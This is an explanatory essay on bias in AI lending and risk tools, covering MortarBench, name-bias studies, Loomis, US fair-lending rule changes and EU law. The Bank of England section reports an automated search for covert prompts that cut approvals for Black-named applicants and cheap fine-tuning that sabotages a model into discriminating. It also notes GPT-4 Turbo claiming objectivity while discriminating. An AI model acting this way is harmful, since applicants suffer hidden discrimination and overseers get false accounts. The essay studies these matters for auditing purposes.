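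Official documents from 2026 point to wider use of AI but do not establish that language models now approve loans. In April, Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) set rules for companies that sell it mortgages or service them. *Fannie Issues Guidance for Use of AI by Lenders* (Hollier, 2026) reports that the rules took effect on 6 August and require clear policies on the technology's risks. A July version for lenders on apartment buildings describes AI models as "more deeply embedded in critical processes". Both versions cover machine learning in general, including many conventional scoring models, so they do not show how many lenders use chatbots to underwrite.

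Surveys can mislead for the same reason. National Mortgage News' *Mortgage lenders take one step forward, two back in AI use* reported on an earlier Fannie Mae survey in which 22% of lenders had AI or machine learning in limited or trial use, up from 13%. That figure includes any kind of machine learning, so it is not a count of lenders experimenting with ChatGPT.

Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *MortarBench* that firms have begun using language models to help loan officers examine applications. These models do not approve or refuse anyone, but Cook and Kazinnik warn that even a summary or a risk flag from a biased model could sway a human decision.

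### Foreign names in bank statements

MortarBench tests language models on this kind of document work. Toles and colleagues, from Columbia University and the mortgage-technology company Tidalwave, collected questions that users had asked a loan assistant already in service, such as whether an applicant's payroll deposits match the employers on the application and which deposits count as large. They chose 47 questions and created four sets of documents for each. Every set contained a synthetic 60-day bank statement and a standard electronic summary of the application.

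Even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 80.8% on a measure that gives partial credit for incomplete lists. Most of its mistakes were systematic. When Gemini answered a question incorrectly with one set of documents, it was 10.7 times as likely to fail on a second version of the question as when it had answered correctly. Repeating a question would therefore be a poor way to catch its errors.

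To test for bias, the researchers added a deposit to the bank statement, varying only the sender's name, and asked the assistant which deposits could be of foreign origin. Across seven models, the assistant listed the added deposit 15.7% of the time when the sender had an English name and 74.0% of the time when the sender had a non-English name. The table gives the rates for each model.

| Model | English names | Spanish and French names | Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names in their own scripts | The same names in the Latin alphabet |
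|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 35% | 100% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 100% | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20% | 75% | 100% | 83% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 40% | 77% | 50% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30% | 65% | 100% | 57% |

The test used only ten names per language, and asking which deposits "could be" foreign encourages guessing. An unfamiliar script might also be weak evidence of where a payment came from. But millions of Americans have Spanish, Arabic or Chinese names, and nothing else about the deposits differed. The very large gap between scripts also suggests that some models were responding mainly to how a name was written.

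Toles and colleagues reduced the bias by having the assistant rate its confidence in each deposit from 1 to 5 and discarding every answer rated below 5. The average gap between English and non-English names fell from 58 percentage points to 33. On the benchmark's ordinary questions, the same rule made several models miss more of the transactions they should have listed.

A wrongly flagged deposit would probably lead to a request for more paperwork rather than a refusal, but that request could still delay the application or cause it to fail. Bhutta and colleagues found that lenders often gave paperwork as the reason for their unexplained extra denials of Hispanic and Asian applicants. Those denials date from 2018 and 2019, so today's assistants did not cause them, but a biased assistant could add to the problem.

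### From simulated prompts to deployed systems

A lender would give the language model its own instructions, company rules and full documents, and might add a human reviewer. Any of these could shrink or widen the gaps that researchers measure in short prompts. Cook and Kazinnik describe their simple set-up as a worst case. Adding financial details reduced the gap in some of their models, but increased it from 0.13 to 0.32 points in the larger Llama model.

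Full documents can also reveal more about an applicant than a short prompt does. The standard electronic application that Toles and colleagues used can include the borrower's demographics as well as income and debts, so a lender that passed the whole file to a language model might disclose race unintentionally. That would make the experiments that stated applicants' race more relevant than they first appear.

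The effect on borrowers depends on how lenders use the model's advice. Tamkin and colleagues measured only the model's answers, not how they influenced human decisions. In Dane County, showing a judge the pretrial risk assessment's recommendation changed about one bail decision in 18. A loan officer might be equally hard to sway, but a fully automated lender would act on every biased recommendation.

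Simulated applicants also never repay or default, so a paired test can show that a model treats otherwise identical files differently, but not how many reliable borrowers it would refuse. A model that rejected everyone with a thin credit file, whatever their name, could pass the test.

Tamkin and colleagues say the gold standard is to study decisions in specific real-world applications. For a lender, that would mean sending paired files through its complete system and comparing the final decisions, including any made by staff. Outside researchers can test the underlying model, but they usually need the lender's cooperation to test the complete system.

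## Whether a model's stereotypes predict its decisions

If visible errors are good warnings, models that stereotype more in open-ended output should also discriminate more in their decisions. Researchers can test this by measuring both kinds of bias and calculating their correlation across models, which runs from −1 to 1. A correlation near 1 would mean that stereotyping predicts discrimination very well, while one near 0 would mean that it predicts almost nothing.

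The two measures correspond to different harms. When Stable Diffusion drew almost no women as judges, it misrepresented women, which researchers call representational harm. They use the term allocative harm when someone loses money or liberty, for example because a lender refuses a loan or a court detains a defendant on the basis of race. A demeaning picture can be harmful even if it affects no decision, but it is evidence about lending decisions only if the two kinds of bias tend to occur together.

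Most tests so far concern language models, which can both write freely and make decisions. A conventional scorecard produces no text, so any visible stereotypes must come from a different system, and they presumably predict the scorecard's decisions less well.

### Word associations and applications

Older language software represents each word as a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding. Words used in similar contexts have similar embeddings, which also pick up stereotypes. A common test for these, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), compares how close two sets of words are to two others. Suppose male words are on average 0.15 closer to career words than to family words, while female words are 0.05 closer to family words. The difference between the two groups is 0.20, which the test divides by a standard deviation to give its score.

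Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether such scores predict bias in applications. They trained English and Spanish embeddings, deliberately made them more or less biased, and used each version in one of two applications. One detected hate speech. The other worked out whom a pronoun refers to, and may fail to match "she" to a farmer if it links farmers with men.

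Across hundreds of trained models, no relationship between WEAT score and bias held for every task. In the pronoun task, the correlation was moderate and positive for one type of embedding and absent for the other. In English hate speech detection, there was no overall relationship, and in Spanish there was no consistent positive one.

Part of the problem was a mismatch between the tests. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists taken from the applications' own tests. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed weak or absent for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that a strong correlation vanished when the researchers measured internal bias on texts other than the application's. The internal measure then explained only 2.5% of the variation in the application's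 bias.

Newer measures give mixed results too. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compared associations inside three language models with standard tests of their behaviour. Across four behavioural measures, the correlations ranged from 0.77 to 0.94 for Gemma 2 9B and from −0.94 to 1 for Llama 3.1 8B. A stereotype test seems most informative when it closely resembles the task, and generating a picture of a banker is a different task from assessing a mortgage application.

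### The bias transfer hypothesis

Developers often pre-train a language model on a large body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on examples of a particular task. According to the "bias transfer hypothesis", stereotypes from pre-training carry over into the fine-tuned model and cause harm. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested this on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*.

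One task was to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how strongly the model linked "she" or "he" with each of 28 occupations. Afterwards, they compared how often it recognised the occupations of people whose biographies had used "she" and those whose biographies had used "he". The other task was to detect toxic comments, and the risk was that the model might wrongly flag harmless mentions of groups such as gay or Jewish people.

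The researchers then changed the pre-trained model by adding random noise, reducing its gender associations or skipping pre-training. These changes greatly altered its stereotypes but had little effect on its biases after fine-tuning. The model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she", however strongly they corrected the gender associations. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) also found that reducing stereotypes before fine-tuning had limited effect.

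Yet in the unaltered model, stereotypes correlated with later errors, at 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across the groups mentioned in comments. Steed and colleagues attribute most of this correlation to similar cultural patterns in the pre-training and fine-tuning data. The fine-tuning data explained the classifier's bias much better than the pre-trained model's stereotypes did.

This is a problem for developers who hope to prevent discrimination by removing stereotypes. It is less of a problem for the argument from visible errors, because stereotypes can be a warning sign of discrimination without causing it. A correlation of 0.43 accounts for about 18% of the variation between occupations (0.43 squared), enough to help a tester decide which occupations to examine first. But it compares occupations within one model, so it does not show that a model with more stereotypes overall will discriminate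 more than another model.

Cleaning the fine-tuning data did not reliably remove bias either. Balancing the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation barely changed the results. Deleting every mention of the groups from the comments removed the original pattern of bias only in a model that had not been pre-trained. Pre-training therefore still influenced the results, even though adjusting it had little effect.

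### Trick tests and realistic tasks

Many standard bias tests use short, artificial prompts. One test gives the model a fragment such as "accountant is" and compares the probabilities of male and female words coming next. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) calls these "trick tests" and asks whether they predict bias in realistic writing.

The researchers tested seven models from the Llama-2 and Flan-PaLM families on 40 occupations. The realistic tasks were to write a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do a given job, a profile of an imaginary product user, and an exercise for someone learning English. The researchers counted male and female pronouns in the models' responses and applied the same three measures of bias to both kinds of test.

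Among the three Llama-2 models, the middle-sized one was the least biased on every trick test. On the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected by chance. Results from the realistic tasks did not match each other well either. The version of the study published by Lum and colleagues in 2025 reports no significant correlation between results for short and long output.

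The tests covered only seven older models, too few to rule out a modest link, and all of them measured how models depict people rather than how they make decisions. But if the stereotypes a model shows in sentence fragments don't predict those in its bedtime stories, they are a poor basis for predicting its loan decisions.

### Surnames in eight recent models

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) directly compares stereotypes and decisions in recent models. The study used Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an elite background. Eight models first divided 100 points among universities or schools of different status, given only a person's surname. They then scored invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships or legal aid. Each of the 192 candidates appeared in versions with an elite surname, a common surname and no name.

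The table shows how much elite surnames gained over common ones. The last column is in standard deviations so that models that score differently can be compared.

| Model | Extra high-status points | Effect on decision score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.031 |
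| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −0.034 |

Seven of the eight models clearly linked elite surnames with high status. In GPT-5.4 Nano, the link fell just short of statistical significance. But in five models, any effect of the surnames on decisions was smaller than 0.10 standard deviations, the limit the study had set in advance for a practically small effect. The results for the two GPT models were too imprecise to rule out a larger effect, and Llama 4 Maverick slightly favoured elite names.

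The correlation between the two measures was 0.20. With only eight models, the confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so there could still be a strong link. Most of the decision effects were also close to zero, which left little discrimination for the stereotypes to predict. Gemini's result is more informative than the correlation, because the model had the strongest association but no measurable effect on decisions.

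The candidates' files contained relevant evidence, and the main test gave the models explicit scoring rules. Stereotypes might influence decisions more under vaguer instructions, although a smaller test without fixed weights for the evidence found no reliable advantage for elite names. Abdullah X also skipped planned checks in English and on repeated runs because spending had passed a preset limit. These results concern class in Chile rather than race in the United States, but Vohra and Ravikiran's tests of other recent models likewise found no significant racial gaps based on names.

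A stereotype test would not have predicted one effect in the surname study. Qwen 3.7 Max scored candidates about 3 points lower when their files showed a surname, whether elite or common, than when they showed no name.

Associations matter more when a model is asked for them directly. Toles and colleagues asked mortgage assistants which bank deposits "could be" foreign. That wording encouraged the models to guess from the name, so they did not have to carry an association over into a separate decision.

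### Clean answers and unequal treatment

A model can also avoid visible stereotypes and still treat people unequally. In a 2024 Nature study, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave language models text in African American English or Standard American English, without mentioning the speaker's race, and compared the models' judgements of the speakers.

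When asked openly about African Americans, the models expressed fairly positive stereotypes. But they associated African American English with much more negative traits and matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical criminal cases, the models were more likely to suggest convicting those speakers and sentencing them to death. Training on human feedback widened the gap between the models' open statements about race and their judgments of dialect.

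The hypothetical verdicts don't show what would happen in a real court, where a judge would have evidence about the crime. The newest model in the study was GPT-4, so the results may not hold for current models. The newer tests with names don't show whether they do, because a name and a dialect are different signals.

Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues reported a similar split in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025). Models that avoided openly biased statements still associated positive and negative words differently with Black and white people. The surname study found that hidden associations persist in models from 2026. GPT-5.4 Mini never inferred status from a surname when it was allowed to decline, but it gave elite names 41 extra points when forced to answer. But its decisions did not clearly favor elite names.

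A model can give biased advice even when it refuses to discuss race. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (*What's in a Name?*, 2025) found that GPT-4 often refused to answer when a prompt stated someone's race, so they varied only the name in 42 prompts about matters such as how much to offer for a used car or as a starting salary. Across 168,000 answers, names associated with white men generally produced the best outcomes and names associated with Black women the worst.

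Adding a relevant number, such as the car's estimated value, removed the gap in most scenarios. Adding a description without such a number had inconsistent effects and sometimes widened the gap. A mortgage application contains many relevant numbers, which may be one reason names have had small effects in loan experiments. A lender that asked a model to judge an applicant's "character" from a letter would have less protection against such gaps.

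### Race inside a mortgage model

Jagdish Tripathy and Marcus Buckmann of the Bank of England looked for hidden bias in a model whose loan decisions were equal across racial groups. Their May 2026 study, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, mainly concerns Gemma-3-12B, a Google model that researchers can download and inspect. They created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score band, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a name associated with white people and the other a name associated with Black people.

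The model approved 409 of the white-named applications (27.27%) and 407 of the Black-named ones (27.13%). It gave different answers in only 22 pairs, approving just the white-named applicant in 12 and just the Black-named applicant in 10. Its confidence in its decisions was also nearly the same for both groups. Two other models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, showed no significant gaps either.

Tripathy and Buckmann looked for race inside Gemma by comparing the numbers that each of its 48 layers produced for paired applications. At each layer, they took the numbers for each Black-named application, subtracted those for its white-named twin, and averaged the differences over all pairs. The average difference started near zero, grew to a length of about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, and fell to about 8 in the last. It was about 1% of the size of the numbers it was computed from, but much larger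 than the difference between two sets of names from the same race.

They then tested whether this difference could affect decisions, using a method similar to Cook and Kazinnik's control vectors. They took 32 white-named applications that the model had approved and added multiples of the average difference at various layers. In layers 18 to 24, adding 40 times the difference turned almost every approval into a refusal. Changes to the later layers had little effect. But when they added a late layer's difference to layer 24, multiplying it by ten was enough to reverse every approval.

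The effect was lopsided, in that changing the numbers for refused applications in either direction produced hardly any approvals. In Qwen2.5, the method was most effective on Black-named applications, the opposite of the result in Gemma. In Llama 3.1, it disrupted the output too much to reverse decisions reliably.

These experiments show that information related to race can affect the model's decisions when someone amplifies it, but not that it does so in normal use, when the difference isn't multiplied by 40. If the difference is about 1% of the size of the model's internal numbers, multiplying it by 40 changes those numbers by about 40%. The late-layer differences are also larger before amplification, which could explain some of their stronger effect.

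The prompt experiment is more worrying for applicants because it did not require changing the model's internal numbers. A second language model searched for instructions that would lower approvals for Black-named applicants without openly asking for discrimination. The most effective instruction was to look for "social credibility", including in the applicant's name and region. With this instruction, Gemma approved 37.6% of white-named applicants and 10.0% of Black-named ones on 500 new pairs. The most effective instructions from three other searches produced gaps of 22, 8 and 2 percentage points.

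The search was designed to find harmful instructions, so it does not show how often a lender would write one by accident. The two instructions with the largest gaps also told the model to consider the applicant's name. A lender could avoid that danger by leaving names out of the prompt, although other details might still suggest race.

The researchers also trained Gemma to refuse Black-named applicants by adjusting 5,888 of its 12 billion parameters, which cost less than a dollar in computing time. This shows that someone could sabotage a model cheaply, but it is weak evidence that Gemma was already prejudiced, since similar training might teach a model to refuse applicants with any recognisable set of names.

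The internal difference had no measurable effect on the chance of approval for applicants assessed with the original prompt. The risk comes from later changes to the prompt or the model, so Tripathy and Buckmann want regulators to require internal tests as well as tests of decisions. Internal tests could reveal a weakness before it affects anyone, but a lender that rejected every model with an internal trace of race might reject many that treat applicants equally.

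### False alarms and false reassurance

The surname study gives a rough idea of how often stereotypes raise false alarms. If a clear association with elite surnames counts as an alarm, seven of the eight models raised one. In five of those seven, the effect on decisions was practically nil, so at least 71% of the alarms were false by the study's standard. Of the other two models, one had an inconclusive result and one gave elite names a small advantage. Seven models are far too few to give a reliable rate.

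The rate of false reassurance is harder to estimate because only one model lacked a clear association, and its decision result was inconclusive. There are individual examples, however. In tests by Bowen and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo produced text claiming it was objective but approved fewer Black applicants than otherwise identical white ones. In the 2024 reanalysis of word embeddings, software for interpreting pronouns performed noticeably worse on one gender pattern than another even when the WEAT score was zero.

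Both rates also depend on how common discrimination is. Suppose 50 of 100 models visibly stereotype, and the correlation between stereotyping and discriminating is 0.2, close to the correlation in the surname study. The table compares two possibilities.

| | Half of all models discriminate | One in ten discriminates |
|---|---|---|
| Models with visible stereotypes that discriminate | 30 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
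| Models without them that discriminate | 20 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| False alarms, as a share of alarms | 40% | 84% |
| False reassurances, as a share of clean results | 40% | 4% |

A lender could not responsibly approve or reject a model on its stereotypes alone. Finding no stereotypes offers little reassurance if discrimination is common. If discrimination is rare, most models flagged for stereotypes do not discriminate, and finding no stereotypes adds little to what the low rate already implies.

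Testing the decisions directly can cost very little. Abdullah X paid about $3 for the 8,256 answers in the main experiment. A lender could use visible stereotypes to choose which names, dialects and groups to include in its own tests.

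## Legal duties to test scores and explain decisions

Janelle Shane proposed running 10,000 loan applications through an algorithm and asked companies to show the data. She told VentureBeat that she wanted a "top-down requirement" for such checks.

American law encourages lenders to test themselves but gives them a reason to keep the results private. Regulation B (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*), which carries out the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending, covers self-testing. A lender that tests itself voluntarily can withhold the results from regulators and from people who sue it, as long as it corrects any likely violation it finds. The protection applies to tests that create new data, such as submitting 10,000 invented applications, but not to analyses of existing loan files. A lender loses the protection if it publishes the results.

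### Loomis and the secret formula

The best-known American ruling on a risk score concerns sentencing, not bail. Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His presentence report included COMPAS scores, which rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision, and sentenced him to six years in confinement followed by five under supervision.

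The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) addresses three objections Loomis raised to his COMPAS scores. He argued that he could not check their accuracy because Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret, that they described groups instead of him as an individual, and that COMPAS took his sex into account. An expert for the defence added that judges did not know whether the tool compared defendants with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

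The court upheld the sentence without dissent. On secrecy, it held that Loomis could at least check the inputs. The COMPAS report listed 21 questions with his answers, including 12 earlier arrests, and he had the same report as the judge. On sex, the court reasoned that men and women reoffend at different rates, so a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both. Loomis had not argued that using sex violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, so the court did not decide the issue.

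The answer on secrecy is weak because a defendant who sees the inputs can correct a wrong arrest count but cannot tell whether the formula gives 12 arrests too much weight. To judge that, he would need both the formula and a study of how well it predicts, and Wisconsin had not yet completed such a study of its own population.

The court did restrict how judges use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence, and any presentence report with COMPAS scores must warn them that:

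- Northpointe has kept the weights and the calculation secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
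- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court allowed these warnings to be updated as new evidence appeared. The third warning reflects ProPublica's analysis, published seven weeks before the ruling. But it gives judges little help, because it omits how large the problem is and what to do about it. A judge who responded by discounting Black defendants' scores would be sentencing people by race.

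The restrictions are also hard to enforce. Loomis's judge had cited the scores while ruling out probation, which comes close to using them to decide on imprisonment. The judge later said the sentence would have been exactly the same without them, and the Supreme Court concluded that they had received "little or no weight". No one can verify such a statement from a single case, and measuring a score's influence on a judge required a randomised trial in Dane County.

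### Risk tools since Loomis

The United States Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, so the ruling binds courts only in Wisconsin. Two other states have since opened their pretrial tools to much closer inspection.

Idaho was the first state with a law specifically on the transparency of these tools, according to EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019). The Idaho Legislature's *Idaho Code § 19-1910* (2026) opens the data and records used to build and validate a tool to public inspection, auditing and testing. Defendants may review all the calculations behind their scores, and builders and users cannot refuse by claiming a trade secret. A defendant in Loomis's position could therefore examine the weights as well as the inputs.

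The original version of the Idaho Legislature's *H0118* (2019) would have banned each pretrial risk assessment tool until the state had shown it to be "free of bias" against any legally protected group, but the enacted version has no such condition. Taken literally, the condition might have been impossible to meet, because a score cannot satisfy every common standard of fairness when rearrest rates differ between groups.

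The California Legislature's *SB36* (2019) requires pretrial agencies to publish the items, scoring and weights of every tool they use, along with studies of its accuracy. According to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release*, agencies must validate their tools at least every three years, and the council reports annually on release outcomes and possible bias. These rules come close to what Shane wanted, although the studies lack outcomes for people whom judges detained.

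*Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism* (Loudermilk Bhatia, 2024), a thesis based on corrections data and expert interviews, found that COMPAS risk levels in Wisconsin may not correspond to sentence lengths. This would be expected if judges obeyed the Loomis limits, but they may have departed from the scores for other reasons. The thesis calls for rigorous outside validation and for judges to explain their decisions.

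### Specific reasons for refusing credit

When an American lender refuses credit, it must give the applicant the specific main reasons or explain how to request them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not specific enough. Under Regulation B, the lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant.

A lender that uses a table of points can read the reasons for its decision from the table. The applicant in the opening section lost 40 points for two late payments and 20 for card debt, so a letter would list the late payments first. The applicant could check whether both payments were really late and would know what to improve.

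More complex models make this harder because the effect of one fact can depend on another. Suppose a model estimates the following risks of default, and the lender refuses anyone above 14%.

| | No recent missed payment | Recent missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Light card use | 5% | 5% |
| Heavy card use | 5% | 25% |

An applicant with heavy card use and a missed payment has a 25% risk of default. Removing either fact would lower the risk to 5%, so each seems responsible for the full 20-point increase. But adding either fact alone to a clean file would change nothing, so each also seems responsible for none of it. A popular method based on Shapley values, from game theory, averages each fact's effect over the possible orders of adding them and assigns 10 points to each. All three calculations are correct, and with hundreds of inputs they can produce different lists of main reasons.

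Another problem is that a language model can write a convincing but inaccurate explanation of what determined its answer, as GPT-4 Turbo did when it wrote that it ignored personal characteristics. The CFPB told lenders in 2022 that they must give accurate reasons however complex their model is. A lender that cannot work out why its model refused an applicant therefore has a legal problem even if the refusal was fair.

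Even accurate reasons would not reveal a pattern across applicants. In the earlier example, where the score depended only on district, an applicant could learn from a truthful letter that the district was the reason, but not that the lender had refused 80% of group B and only 20% of group A.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

If that lender chose the district score to keep group B out, it committed disparate treatment, even though the formula doesn't include race. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race. If the lender chose the score only because data on districts were cheap, the legal question is disparate impact, which means using a neutral rule that harms one group more than others without adequate justification.

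Courts have traditionally examined disparate impact in three steps. Applicants from group B would first show that the rule causes the gap in refusals. The lender could answer that using district serves a legitimate business purpose because it helps to predict default. The applicants could then point to an alternative that serves the same purpose with less harm, such as a score that also uses income, which would predict default better and approve 60 of the 100 people in group B instead of 20.

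That score would still approve 90 people in group A. The remaining gap would be lawful if no alternative met the lender's needs with less harm, so the doctrine does not require the equal results that Stewart Baker feared. He could reply that a cautious lender might equalise its results anyway to avoid being sued.

The two kinds of discrimination require different tests. A paired test can reveal disparate treatment, but the district score would pass it. To find the score's disparate impact, a tester would need to know where real applicants from each group live and what they earn.

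### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to avoid using disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. On 13 November the CFPB proposed removing it from Regulation B (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026). HousingWire reports that the agency received about 64,500 comments. The agency still adopted the rule largely as proposed on 22 April 2026. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

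The new rule removes the "effects test" from the regulation and states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits, and the CFPB's reasoning is that this phrase does not refer to an action's effects, according to KPMG (2026). The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) argues that the rule severely weakens the agency's fair-lending enforcement.

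Disparate treatment remains illegal after the change, and some disparate-impact claims are still available. Mortgages also fall under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in 2015 allows disparate-impact claims. The change therefore matters most for credit cards, car loans and student loans. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not accept the agency's reading. People generally have five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so a lender that stopped testing in 2026 could face claims in 2031 under a different interpretation of the law.

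Outside testers will also have less data. On 1 May 2026 the CFPB removed loan prices and reasons for denial from the data it will collect on small-business loans. It said the old requirements would raise the cost of credit. Without those fields, researchers will find it harder to tell whether a gap between groups has an explanation other than discrimination.

### Enforcement by the states

States can still apply their own laws. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. The state alleged that Earnest's underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. It also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact and had trained models on arbitrary human decisions. The settlement requires the company to test its models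 and strengthen oversight of them.

The complaints about colleges and human decisions match warnings Shane gave in 2019. The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. But it shows that a state can penalise a lender for not running the kind of test that federal regulators have stopped asking for.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have imposed a more general duty, requiring companies to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in high-risk systems, including those used in lending. In May 2026, before the Act took effect, the state replaced it with a narrower law that drops this duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) describes the new approach as notice, recordkeeping and human review. The new law is due to apply from 1 January 2027, although Davis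 Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay it.

### European rulings on credit scores

European law already gives people strong rights to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, limits when software alone can make decisions that seriously affect someone. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, argued that it only supplied scores and that banks made the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to grant credit.

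Without that ruling, a bank could have said that it did not know how the agency calculated the score, and the agency could have said that it had not refused anyone.

A later case settled what the agency has to explain. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (Recent Developments in European Consumer Law, 2025).

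The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling, under which the company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be a concise and intelligible explanation. It might be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. On the invented scorecard, the lender could say that one late payment instead of two would have raised the applicant's score from 520 to 540, enough for approval.

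A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then balances the company's interests against the customer's. National law cannot rule out access in every case that involves a trade secret. The Wisconsin court, by contrast, left Northpointe's formula secret and warned judges about it. A European customer who is refused a €10 phone contract therefore has a better chance of learning how a score works than Loomis did when he faced prison.

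### The AI Act's classification by use

The GDPR cases concern individuals who ask for an explanation. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a duty to test systems before anyone complains, and whether a system is covered depends mainly on what it is for. The Act classifies systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with tools that help law-enforcement authorities assess the risk that someone will reoffend. Developers of high-risk systems must test them, examine their data for bias, document how they work and allow for human oversight. The Act also bans predictions of crime based solely on profiling or personality traits.

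Developers of image and text generators have a different duty: they must mark the output so that other software can recognise it as artificial. A viewer could learn from the mark that Rona Wang's portrait was AI-generated, but the rule does not require the generator to preserve her features. However, if a bank builds a general-purpose language model into a system for assessing creditworthiness, that system counts as high-risk.

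The generators' duties came first. According to Steptoe, the transparency rules generally began on 2 August 2026, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. The same regulation postponed the main duties for credit and criminal-justice systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

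Scoring systems on the market before December 2027 are exempt from the new duties unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A bank could therefore avoid the duties by keeping an old model, even if a better one would treat applicants more fairly.

The 2026 regulation removes one obstacle to testing. Checking whether a score harms an ethnic group usually requires data on ethnicity, which European privacy law tightly restricts. Companies may now use such data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate, but they must delete it afterwards. Studies of how a score affects actual customers often require data on real people's ethnicity, but paired tests with invented applicants do not.

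### Does classification by use replace the argument?

The AI Act makes the argument from visible errors largely unnecessary for the systems it covers. A European bank will have to test a new credit model because a wrong refusal can harm an applicant, whether or not image generators still make visible errors. This reason for testing does not depend on the two technologies failing for the same reasons, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection does not weaken the case for this kind of law.

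Classifying systems by use does not address every concern behind the argument. Someone has to decide which uses belong on the list, and a table of points written entirely by hand may not count as AI under the Act, even though Dan Luu's examples suggest that such simple software can also be unfair.

Haber argues in *The Invisible Ripple Effect* that the Act focuses on institutions and generally overlooks professionals who use consumer chatbots on their own. He cites a database that had recorded 979 court cases involving AI-invented material by 1 March 2026. A loan officer might likewise paste an application into a chatbot for a summary, even though the bank never chose or tested that chatbot for lending. The chatbot's known mistakes are then direct evidence about the tool in use, and the bank has good reason to set rules for its staff before the law requires them.
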